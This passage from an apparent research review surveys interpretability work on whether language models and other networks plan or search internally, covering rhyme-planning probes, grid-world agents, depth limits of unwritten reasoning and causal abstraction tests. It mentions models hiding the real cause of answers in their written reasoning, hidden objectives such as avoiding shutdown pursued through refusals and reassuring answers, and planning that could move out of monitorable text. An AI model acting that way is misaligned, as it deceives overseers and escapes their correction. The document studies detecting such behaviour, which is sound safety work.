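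### Storing a rhyme and using it

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish what probes find from what interventions find. A planning-compatible representation exists at a given token and layer if a probe can read the future rhyme there much better than at other positions. The stricter term, causally active planning site, applies only if replacing the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme substantially shifts the output toward that rhyme.

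On ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guesses based on how common each token is. In couplets, however, probes at the line break could often predict the rhyme, which also came about eight tokens later on average. In the largest models of all three families tested (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), a probe at the line break clearly outperformed one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

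Activations at the line break could encode the rhyme without any later computation using it, because attention may have copied the sound of the previous word there. To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched activations from one poem into another. For example, they took a line about "silent doom" and patched in activations from a version ending in "silent dread". In a successful case, the model continued with "heard a creaking bed", which rhymes with "dread".

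The results below are for patching all layers at once, with 100 completions for each figure.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time and found that changing the last word shifted the rhyme in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Changing the line break became effective at about the same layer and peaked at layer 33, where it shifted the rhyme in 63% of samples. The information had apparently moved from the last word to the line break. With only five pairs of poems, the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%, but even the lower end is far above the other models' results.

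Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. Patching three or fewer of these heads had almost no effect, but patching all five shifted the rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter test that isolated the route from the last word through these heads to the line break, the rhyme shifted in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the effect of patching everything at the line break. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

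The experiment measured only the final rhyme, so it is evidence of forward planning in Gemma-3-27B but not of backward planning. It also shows that probes can overstate planning, since anyone who relied on them would have concluded that the largest models in all three families plan at the line break.

### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues reach a much broader conclusion, calling latent planning a universal mechanism after testing 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference between the two averages to steer a single token.

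Steering activations at the last word of the first line worked in every model, while steering them at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The line-break result agrees well with Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma2, so the main disagreement is about how to interpret the effect at the last word. Maar and colleagues treat this effect as evidence that the model stores the planned rhyme at that word. But the second line has to rhyme with that word, so changing the word's activations may be much like changing the word in the prompt. A model that retrieved the rhyme only just before writing it, as Hanna and Ameisen's circuit suggests, would respond the same way.

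Maar and colleagues had a better test for backward planning. One model followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If it often chose a word that rhymed with "brick" without seeing "brick", the rest of the line must have been leading toward that sound.

All 23 models did this more often than chance. Lines written under steering led toward the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines led toward the original one. Since the first lines had not changed, their subject matter alone cannot explain the result. In four examples from Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of steering's effect on word choice in the middle or near the end of the line.

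These findings can be reconciled with those of Hanna and Ameisen. In their test, the model could still see the first line and was still being steered, so it may have been able to find the new rhyme after almost any words. Slight preparation would then have mattered little. Maar and colleagues removed these aids, which made weak preparation easier to detect. The two studies also set different standards for articles. In all 23 models, steering toward a different answer changed how often the model wrote "a" or "an", but that is much easier than reliably choosing the right one.

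Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four small open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available transcoders. When a prompt stopped just before the rhyme, inserting a feature for a new word worked at the end of the prompt but not at the line break. When the prompt stopped at the line break and the model had to write the whole line, the feature took effect immediately. In one set of tests, the new word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end didn't change to match. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the inserted word and "out" fits the original rhyme.

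Those features may have been the wrong ones, since Jacopin had chosen them for their ability to make a model produce a word. In a second test, which needed no features, Jacopin replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from an otherwise identical poem with a different rhyme. This shifted the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when no activations were replaced. The activations differed between the two poems, so the line break contained some information about the rhyme that the model didn't use. Jacopin says the tests failed to find planning at this scale, but doesn't claim that they refute it in Haiku.

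Results of this kind also depend on the details of the intervention. In one of Jacopin's tests, inserting one feature multiplied a word's probability by 3.5, while inserting another in its place multiplied it by 33,860, though even then the probability was below 1%. Jacopin also found that the steering vectors of Maar and colleagues vary about tenfold in length between models, so the same multiplier steers some models much more strongly than others.

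Size explains only part of the disagreement. Planning generally gets stronger in larger models of the same family, but Gemma2 9B uses the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Nobody has yet identified what in a model's design or training causes the difference.

### Evidence from larger models

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a later model from the same company. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewarded descriptions that made the reconstruction accurate.

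The description of the activations at the line break after "grab it" mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and used the difference to steer the model at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

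The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, including one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Such descriptions can also contain false details, so the researchers used steering to check them. The experiment involved only one couplet, but it gives causal evidence of a plan at the line break in a more recent model.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a reason to be careful about calling every representation of an unsaid word a plan. It introduces a method for finding directions in the activations that, on average across many contexts, make a model more likely to produce a given word now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the method found representations of "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model seems to reason silently with representations of words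 it could say, including some it never says.

Some of these unspoken words might be more useful than planned rhymes in a search for mistaken objectives. In a model trained to write malicious code, the method found "secretly" and "trick". Such words can suggest an intention but don't show whether the model has formed a plan to carry it out.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues studied a task with a goal outside the text, in which a model had to move through a grid. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that could reason in writing before choosing a move. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids (7 × 7), but 79% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model did not seem to depend on particular layouts.

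The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it may have acquired a separate goal of collecting keys, or it may have incorrectly represented keys as useful for reaching the goal. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

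#### Mistaken maps

A behavioural score such as MEG measures a system's moves against the real grid, but a model that fails there may be choosing good moves for an inaccurate internal map. Arghal and colleagues used their probes to reconstruct the map in the model's activations at each step. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many failures came from inaccurate maps rather than from not pursuing the goal.

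The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. There are only four possible moves, so some of the agreement could be chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one, so the probes did not fully capture the model's information about the grid.

#### Plans before and after reasoning

The researchers also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The probe could not use its early predictions to work out the later ones, which made it harder for the probe to do the planning itself. The researchers compared activations from just before and just after the model's written reasoning.

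| What the probe read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

Reasoning made the next move easier to decode, but it made the map and longer plans harder to decode. Before reasoning, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares.

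Patching these activations in a single layer, at the tokens that the probes had read, did not change the model's moves. Patching changed the moves only when it covered every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. Changing every layer of the grid description is close to giving the model a different grid. The readable plans are therefore similar to the unused rhymes in Qwen3 and Llama-3, in that the information is present but the experiments did not establish that the model acts on it.

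### When the plan is in the text

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to fit a whole plan into one pass through its layers. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how much difference this makes. In their puzzle, several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the connections and gives the end of one path as the target, and the model must immediately name the first point on that path. All the first points look equally plausible, so the model has to trace the connections between the target and the central point.

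They trained models on paths of a single length and gave them feedback only on the final answer. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to solve three-step paths. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven with its hidden reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a model counted as solving a given length if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of paths.

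When trained instead to write out each step back from the target, the models solved paths of 20 steps, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

The limit seems to come mainly from the difficulty of discovering the method. Models trained on five steps could handle up to eight, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. In earlier work by other researchers, small transformers trained on easy and hard puzzles together managed at least 15 steps in a single pass.

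Xu and colleagues argue that if similar limits apply to other tasks, models will have to write out complicated plans, which people could then monitor. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also points to such limits, reporting that activations during written reasoning usually predict only the next two tokens well, except in tasks with regular patterns.

This reassurance depends on how developers train their models. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to extend its hidden states several steps ahead before it outputs a visible token. The method improved performance on planning tasks such as Sudoku. If methods like this became common, planning that now appears in text could move back into the activations.

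A model can also write out reasoning for a decision it has already made. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models toward wrong answers, and the models often wrote plausible arguments for those answers without mentioning the nudge. Maar and colleagues consider this latent planning because the model seems to choose the answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it. Limiting the depth of latent planning would not prevent this, since the hidden part of the plan can be as short as a single answer.

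#### Where the optimizer is

A model that writes out three routes, assesses each and picks the best has searched in the ordinary sense. Whether this makes it an internal optimizer depends on whether we count the written text as part of the system. A single forward pass may only produce the next token of the comparison. But each pass also takes the earlier text as input, and over many passes the model and its text together generate candidates and choose between them. For a model that normally reasons in writing, it makes more sense to include the text, because the model cannot carry out the same search without it.

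A written search makes some of the evidence much easier to collect. Finding competing routes in the Sokoban network took months of work on the weights, whereas a researcher can read the options in a written search. Researchers can also intervene without examining the network's internals, by deleting an option or changing an assessment in the text and checking whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the written search probably didn't determine the choice.

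The objective may be harder to find than the search. A model can write that one plan is better than another without giving the real reason for the preference, which comes from computations in the activations. Someone looking for a mistaken objective would still need to examine the activations, but could concentrate on those from when the model compares plans.

### Is planning a word pursuing a goal?

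In some ways, the planned "rabbit" resembles a goal. The model represents the word before writing it, and that representation influences the words leading up to it. The planned word can also be replaced, as in the target swap that NicholasKees and janus proposed. When researchers replace "rabbit" with "green", the model often writes a different line that leads to "green". Maar and colleagues call the planned word a "goal token".

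But the planned word is at most a short-lived means to something else. It stops being a target as soon as the line ends, and a different first line would have produced a different target. By contrast, a route-finder that seeks green things has the same objective in every maze. The equivalent in a poem would be whatever makes the model choose "rabbit" over "habit", such as a preference for lines that rhyme and make sense. None of these experiments has identified such an objective or shown that the model rates complete lines before choosing one.

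The standard that Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban leads to a similar judgement. Haiku represents where the line will end, and this influences the words it writes, but the experiments do not show that it evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, which hints that the model considers alternatives, but it could choose the word with the more active feature without predicting how either line would turn out.

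The target is also part of the model's own output, and MacDermott and colleagues expected MEG to reveal little for goals of this kind. The rhyme experiments largely avoid this problem because the researchers found the target inside the network and changed it. However, the experiments still concern only what the model will say, and don't address what it is trying to bring about by saying it.

The hidden objectives that worry safety researchers might never appear as particular words. A model with the objective of avoiding shutdown, for example, could pursue it through refusals, suggestions and reassuring answers that share no vocabulary. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from these larger actions and tracing back through the network to find what caused them. Researchers would first have to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the action, and few have tried so far.

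## Can a definition be neither too strict nor too loose?

The experiments on games and language models each tested for something more specific than optimization, such as a route across a board or a rhyme at a line break. Researchers had hoped that finding a search process inside a network would reveal the network's goal and perhaps let them replace it. In 2024 the alignment researcher Rubi Hudson argued from four premises that looking for such a process may not be worth the effort.

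1. Search takes many forms, which have little in common.
2. A strict definition covers only some of these forms, so a researcher who relies on it will miss a network that searches in another way.
3. A definition that covers all of them is too broad to check.
4. Many forms of search have no consistent objective, so finding one may not reveal a goal.

Hudson supports the first premise with three examples. One method generates options at random, scores them, and uses the best to guide the next batch. Gradient descent starts with a single option and keeps changing it. Binary search starts with every option and discards half of those left at each step. A tester looking for a list of scored candidates would recognize only the random method, because gradient descent holds one candidate at a time and binary search holds a range. A search can also work through outcomes or intermediate points, such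 as the chokepoints of a maze, instead of actions.

Hudson then tries to write a definition that covers every kind of search. Roughly, a search starts with some options, repeatedly uses them to produce new sets of options, and stops when it has chosen one action. Even a thermostat choosing between "up" and "down" nearly fits this definition. Hudson thinks it includes every process that people could reasonably call search, but is useless because a researcher couldn't tell from it what to look for.

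The premises support the conclusion that no definition is perfect. Whether any definition is useful depends on how much real search the strict ones miss and how much the loose ones wrongly count as search.

### A messy stack of heuristics

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, gives reasons to expect that strict definitions miss a lot. It predicts that networks will combine many heuristics with fragments of search, rather than contain a recognizable optimizing module. A chess grandmaster with one second to move does something similar, relying on quick judgements that come from years of slower calculation.

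Like NicholasKees and janus, the essay argues mainly that a network has limited layers, so it would probably play better if it used them for good heuristics instead of a few steps of tree search. Networks can also represent many features in the same activations, which lets them apply many heuristics at once. The essay cites as evidence that the Go program AlphaGo Zero still plays very well without its tree search, but acknowledges that the program's network might be simulating moves internally.

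It also made testable predictions. Models trained on mazes, chess or small optimization problems would not repeat one simple procedure the way a human-designed algorithm does. A general-purpose language model would use different circuits for chess and Go, even though tree search can play both.

#### What later studies found

Studies of pathfinding partly contradict the essay. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes a six-layer transformer trained to find paths in trees, which are branching diagrams without loops. The model starts at the target and climbs one connection per layer, up to five. This kind of repetition is contrary to the essay's expectation. If the path is too long, the model climbs from several points at once and makes an informed guess. However, each point has only one connection leading up, so the climb involves no choice.

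The transformer in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) instead stores, for every point in a network of connections, the set of points reachable from it, and merges these sets from layer to layer. If each layer doubles the distance covered, four layers cover 16 steps. This method explains almost all of the model's answers, though the model may also use other heuristics on some examples. A third model, in *Spectral Journey* (2025), finds shortest paths by representing the connections as points in an internal space and using the distances between them.

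The essay therefore seems wrong about repetition but right that learned methods would be varied and unfamiliar. A test designed to find one of these three methods would probably miss the other two. The Sokoban network also repeats a simple procedure, but it is recurrent, and the essay said its arguments would need rethinking for recurrent networks.

The essay's most specific prediction was that networks would not rediscover dynamic programming, a standard solution to the knapsack problem. The problem is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, and dynamic programming solves it by filling in a table of the best results for smaller limits. A commenter expected networks to rediscover this method if they had more layers than the largest weight, and one of the essay's authors replied that such a finding would change their view "quite a bit".

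Nobody appears to have looked inside a network to settle this. The closest evidence is behavioural. *KNARsack* (2025) includes tests on the related problem of choosing numbers that add up to a target. With 16 numbers and a target of 16, a network trained with hints about the intermediate steps solved every problem, while one trained without hints solved 35%. With a target of 64, both solved only about a quarter. Training without hints evidently did not produce a reliable dynamic programming solution, but a network that fails at a task is poor evidence about how a successful one would do it.

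For arithmetic, the answer can depend heavily on how a model was trained. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced language models' answers to neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range. Together, these neurons, which the researchers call a "bag of heuristics", explain most of the models' accuracy. By contrast, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports causal evidence of exact algorithms in small transformers trained only on addition and subtraction. Many of these transformers were more than 99.999% accurate. A single model might also contain both heuristics and exact algorithms. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that heuristics described its models well, but could not rule out exact calculation alongside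 them.

The closest evidence on the prediction about chess and Go comes from programming tasks. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that the small model Gemma-2-2B plans on some tasks and improvises on similar ones, and can switch between the two from one token to the next. A researcher who tested only a few prompts could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether the model plans.

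The choice of tool can have the same effect. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that methods based on directions in a model's activations could find how it recalls facts, but none found its planning. A method that splits activations into sparse features did. Jacopin gives three possible reasons why a search for planned rhymes in small models might fail: the models are too small to plan, the tool cannot detect their plans, or they choose the rhyme only when they reach it. A negative result from a strict test often cannot rule out any of the three.

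### Mapping a network onto an algorithm

Causal abstraction seems to avoid the problem, because researchers can specify any algorithm, however unfamiliar, and test whether the network implements it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a matching task. The input is four shapes in two pairs, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One possible algorithm makes three comparisons:

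- B₁: do the first two shapes match?
- B₂: do the last two shapes match?
- Answer: are B₁ and B₂ the same?

Suppose the input is circle, circle, square, star. B₁ is "match" and B₂ is "no match", so the answer is "no". If we replace B₁ with its value from another input where the first pair doesn't match, the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". To test a network, we use activation patching to make the same swap where the network seems to represent B₁, and check whether the network's answer also becomes "yes". In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two units together represent B₁ by being equal exactly when the first two shapes match.

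Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same answer ÷ all swaps tried

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this as its graded measure of how faithfully an algorithm describes a network. The score is the percentage of swaps tried on which the algorithm and the network agree, though guessing would give about 50% in a task with two possible answers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) adds that the score people need depends on what they will use it for, and that safety may require perfect agreement on some kinds of input.

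#### The mapping

Before making a swap, researchers have to decide which activations correspond to B₁. This choice is called the alignment mapping, and it can be more or less flexible.

The strictest option assigns each variable its own set of neurons. This failed for a network that had learned the matching task through training, because networks often spread information across overlapping groups of neurons. A looser option first rotates the activations, so that a variable can correspond to a direction across many neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the usual method, distributed alignment search, which finds a suitable rotation by gradient descent. The method worked for the trained network. The loosest option allows any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated.

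Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the loosest option makes the test worthless. Under the following conditions, a network counts as carrying out every algorithm that solves its task:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all texts are.
- Each layer keeps all the information in the input.
- Every possible answer can be produced by some setting of each layer's activations.
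- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each layer still contains the whole input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can calculate from the activations what the algorithm would have computed at that point. After a swap, it can select activations that make the remaining layers give the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performed.

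Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that shows how this can happen. The circuit stores whether the first pair of shapes matches. Separately, it computes the final answer from all four shapes in one step and stores that. It never stores whether the second pair matches, but we can work this out from the other two values. If the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match. If a mapping includes this calculation, the circuit counts as carrying out all three comparisons.

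The result implies that if a network has memorized the moves of a tree-search program and meets the conditions, some mapping makes it count as running the tree search. MEG cannot distinguish the chess table from the chess program because it uses only behaviour. With an unrestricted mapping, even a test that examines every activation cannot distinguish them.

#### Perfect scores for untrained networks

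Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They gave language models from the Pythia family sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested uses the order of the names to determine the answer.

A flexible mapping scored 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible mapping scored nearly 100% from the start. Scores with a rotation rose only as the model improved. On the matching task, flexible mappings scored over 80% on an untrained network.

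However, the flexible mappings scored low when the researchers tested them on different names from the ones used to find them. The mappings had apparently memorized facts about particular names instead of capturing a variable that the model uses for any name.

A perfect score can also be uninformative when the mapping is simple. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself, though that interpretation explains nothing.

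### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers had a similar dispute decades earlier. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every simple program that takes no input. For example, a program might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock's exact physical condition never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so we can divide that period into seven one-minute stages and label them A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Under these labels, the rock has run the program.

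Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that running a program also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that has no label. Most programs also have states that a particular run doesn't reach, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

This reply is insufficient. Chalmers shows that an object with a reliable clock and a dial satisfies these conditions for every program without input. Programs with input are harder to imitate, but a device that records its inputs can do it if its outputs are right. For example, suppose a program works out whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result. A device that always outputs 0 would count as running this program if it also had a dial and a record of its inputs. A giant lookup table might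 likewise count as running any program with the same outputs.

Chalmers therefore also requires that the program's state consist of many parts, each in its own region of the object, and that these parts affect one another as the program specifies. Very few objects meet this requirement for a complex program.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem about networks as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. Causal abstraction already uses swaps to test what would happen in other circumstances. But an unrestricted mapping can mix all of a layer's activations before dividing them into parts, so it does not preserve Chalmers's separate regions. Chalmers's solution amounts to restricting the mapping.

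*Computation in Context* (2024) concludes that no reply to Putnam has clearly won the philosophical dispute. Bishop replied to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, and *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) restates the argument that, over a limited period with known inputs, a simple counter can go through the same sequence of states as any program. That may matter for whether a program could be conscious, the question Putnam and Bishop had in mind, but it matters less here because a safety tester wants to know how a network will behave on inputs that have not yet come up.

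### What the errors cost

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 networks plan, and we must choose between a loose test and a strict one to find them. The loose test catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 10% of the other networks, while the strict test catches 20% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Loose test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Planners caught | 9 | 2 |
| Planners missed | 1 | 8 |
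| False alarms | 99 | About 1 |
| Share of flagged networks that plan | 8% | About 67% |
| Share of unflagged networks that plan | 0.1% | 0.8% |

If the strict test flags a network, the network probably plans, but if it doesn't, the chance that the network plans falls only from 1% to 0.8%. The loose test gives much better reassurance about the networks it clears, but it flags 108 networks, of which 99 are false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the next step is another quick test, but not if it is months of work on each network's weights.

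The results also depend on how common planners are. If 500 of the 1,000 networks planned, the same loose test would catch 450 of them and raise 50 false alarms, so 90% of its alarms would be correct. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests a more extreme case, in which GPT-2 optimizes a little, GPT-3 somewhat more and GPT-4 even more. If every network optimizes to some extent, a yes-or-no test is of little use, and researchers need to measure how much each network optimizes.

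### The definitions side by side

The five hard cases show where each definition is strict or loose. In the row for unrestricted mappings, each case is assumed to be a network that meets the theorem's conditions.

| Definition | Thermostat | Image classifier | Chess table | Tree-search program | Grandmaster with one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search for an explicit objective | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
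| Optimizing system | Yes, with heater and room | Disputable | Yes, with board and opponent | Yes, with board and opponent | Yes, with board and opponent |
| Selection | No | Very weak at most | No | Yes | Possibly |
| High goal-directedness (MEG) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts to changed consequences without redesign | No | No | No | If it receives the new rules | If told beforehand |
| Planning (three conditions) | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
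| Look-ahead or latent planning | No | No | No | Yes | If a later move guides the choice |
| Hudson's broad definition of search | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | Yes | Arguably |
| Search, with any mapping allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions agree about the tree-search program, apart from the condition that it must receive any new rules. They disagree most about the thermostat and the chess table, and several give no firm answer about the grandmaster. The MEG results also depend on whether the tester chooses the right variables.

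The definition based on adapting to changed consequences comes closest to most people's judgement that the grandmaster has a goal and the thermostat, classifier and table do not. But it excludes a planner whose model of the world is fixed, so doing well on these five cases does not make it a reliable test for networks.

### Looking for parts of search

Hudson suggests looking for the steps that make up a search instead of the whole process. These steps include generating options, eliminating them, scoring them, comparing them, merging several into one and selecting a subset. Each is easier to define than search itself, and finding one would give researchers a place to start looking for the others. Even a list of the options a network considers would be a warning if any involved deception or seizing power, though it would not reveal the network's goal.

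Taufeeque and colleagues found steps of this kind in the Sokoban network, including extending and pruning paths. The pathfinding transformer that merges sets of reachable points also carries out one of Hudson's steps, although it doesn't seem to rate any routes.

A single step seems too little to show search, though Hudson considers it strong evidence. An image classifier scores every label and selects the highest, and every language model does the same with possible next tokens, so a test that accepted any one step would be as loose as the broad definition. Stronger evidence would be several steps acting on the same options, with an intervention showing that one depends on another. For example, if researchers disabled the scoring, the network should stop eliminating bad options. Which steps the network is performing can still be ambiguous, because merging two options has the same effect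 as modifying one and eliminating the other.

### Restricting the mapping

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies only if researchers allow any mapping. Researchers can avoid it by allowing only rotations, but then they have to justify that restriction. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by using the size of the activations to mark each symbol's position. A test restricted to rotations could miss these symbols. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained language model, so the restriction is reasonable for now but not certain to be right. Even a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the rotation may have partly learned the task itself.

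*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that even perfect agreement on swaps does not show where a network represents each variable. For that, the mapping must also give each variable a separate block, a requirement similar to Chalmers's.

Researchers can also judge a mapping by its results. If a mapping scores high on an untrained network, a high score on a trained one means little. A mapping that fails on new names has not found a general variable. Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation mainly by how well it predicts. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes with the three-step algorithm should also manage pairs of arrows without relearning the task. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with simple mappings helped predict whether language models would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish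 lira.

For a suspected planner, this would mean finding its options and scores in some mazes, keeping the mapping fixed, and predicting its moves in new kinds of maze. Choosing a mapping would still mean compromising between strict and loose, but errors in either direction would show up as failed predictions.

### Combining tests

A network could have to fail two loose tests before anyone studies it closely. If each test catches 90% of planners and wrongly flags 10% of other networks, and their errors are independent, the expected results are:

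- Planners flagged by both: 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1
- False alarms from both: 990 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 9.9

This is far better than either test alone, because nearly half of the flagged networks would be planners. Combining strict tests helps less, because flagging every network that failed at least one of two independent strict tests would still catch only 36% of the planners.

The weak point is the assumption that the two tests' errors are independent. Behavioural scores go wrong when the tester chooses the wrong variables, while probes go wrong when they read information that the network doesn't use. Because these causes differ, the errors may be partly independent. But if every exit in the test mazes is green, both a behavioural score and a probe can fail to distinguish the colour from the exit. In the worst case, both tests wrongly flag the same 99 networks, so adding the second test doesn't help.

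Scoring each criterion by degree can make a combination of criteria more informative. A network that scores moderately on goal-directedness, adaptation and look-ahead may deserve more attention than one that scores very high on goal-directedness alone, as a thermostat can. It may also be a mistake to test for a single algorithm. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes describing one network with several algorithms, which suits networks that switch between methods.

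### Calibrating on known algorithms

The percentages in the example are invented because nobody knows the real error rates of these tests. Researchers can measure those rates only on networks whose algorithms they already know.

Researchers can build some of these networks deliberately. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018) describes a network with a built-in tree search. The researchers tested it on Sokoban and compared it with a sham version that was identical except that its simulated moves never changed the board or earned any reward. A good test for planning should detect it in the real version but not in the sham. Other networks can learn a known algorithm without anyone building it in. According to *MINAR* (2026), earlier work proved that suitably designed graph networks learn Bellman–Ford, a standard method for finding shortest paths, if training also pushes most of their weights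 toward zero.

Measuring low error rates takes many networks. If a test raised no false alarms on 100 networks that are known not to plan, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% (at the 95% confidence level), or about 30 false alarms per 1,000 such networks. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such networks with no false alarms.

The error rates may also differ for other networks. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the universality hypothesis, that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. If it is true, a test that works on one network should work on others like it. But the three pathfinding transformers learned different methods for related tasks, so calibration on small route-finders may reveal little about a large language model. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* expresses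 particular doubt about this kind of generalization, comparing it to studying how babies plan hand movements to learn how adults would plan to take over the world.

### Defining only the dangerous kind

The same essay proposes giving up the general question. Linear regression might technically count as search, and so might an attention layer, since it goes through many inputs and gives more weight to some, but neither is a reason for alarm. According to the essay, the optimization that matters is the kind that could lead to catastrophe, and long-term planning is the ability that contributes most to it.

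The essay places systems on a spectrum. The low end is a language model that reasons step by step in a long text. The middle is a model that can also write plans to memory and use them later. The high end is an AI that simulates large parts of the world, compares many possible futures, and carries out the plan that scores best on its objective.

This approach removes many false alarms, but it makes the definition depend on more than the network. For example, the same language model moves up the spectrum when someone gives it a memory. The approach could also miss the powerful controller that worries Demski, which might do great harm without planning anything. Testers would still need a way to recognize long-term planning, so they would face the earlier problems again on a smaller scale.

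A narrower target lets researchers set thresholds, such as how many steps ahead a system plans and in how many unfamiliar environments it can do so. The choice of thresholds matters because a system could plan far ahead but only in a narrow domain. The Sokoban network represents moves up to about 50 steps ahead, so it might pass a test of length alone, even though it can only plan how to push boxes around a grid.
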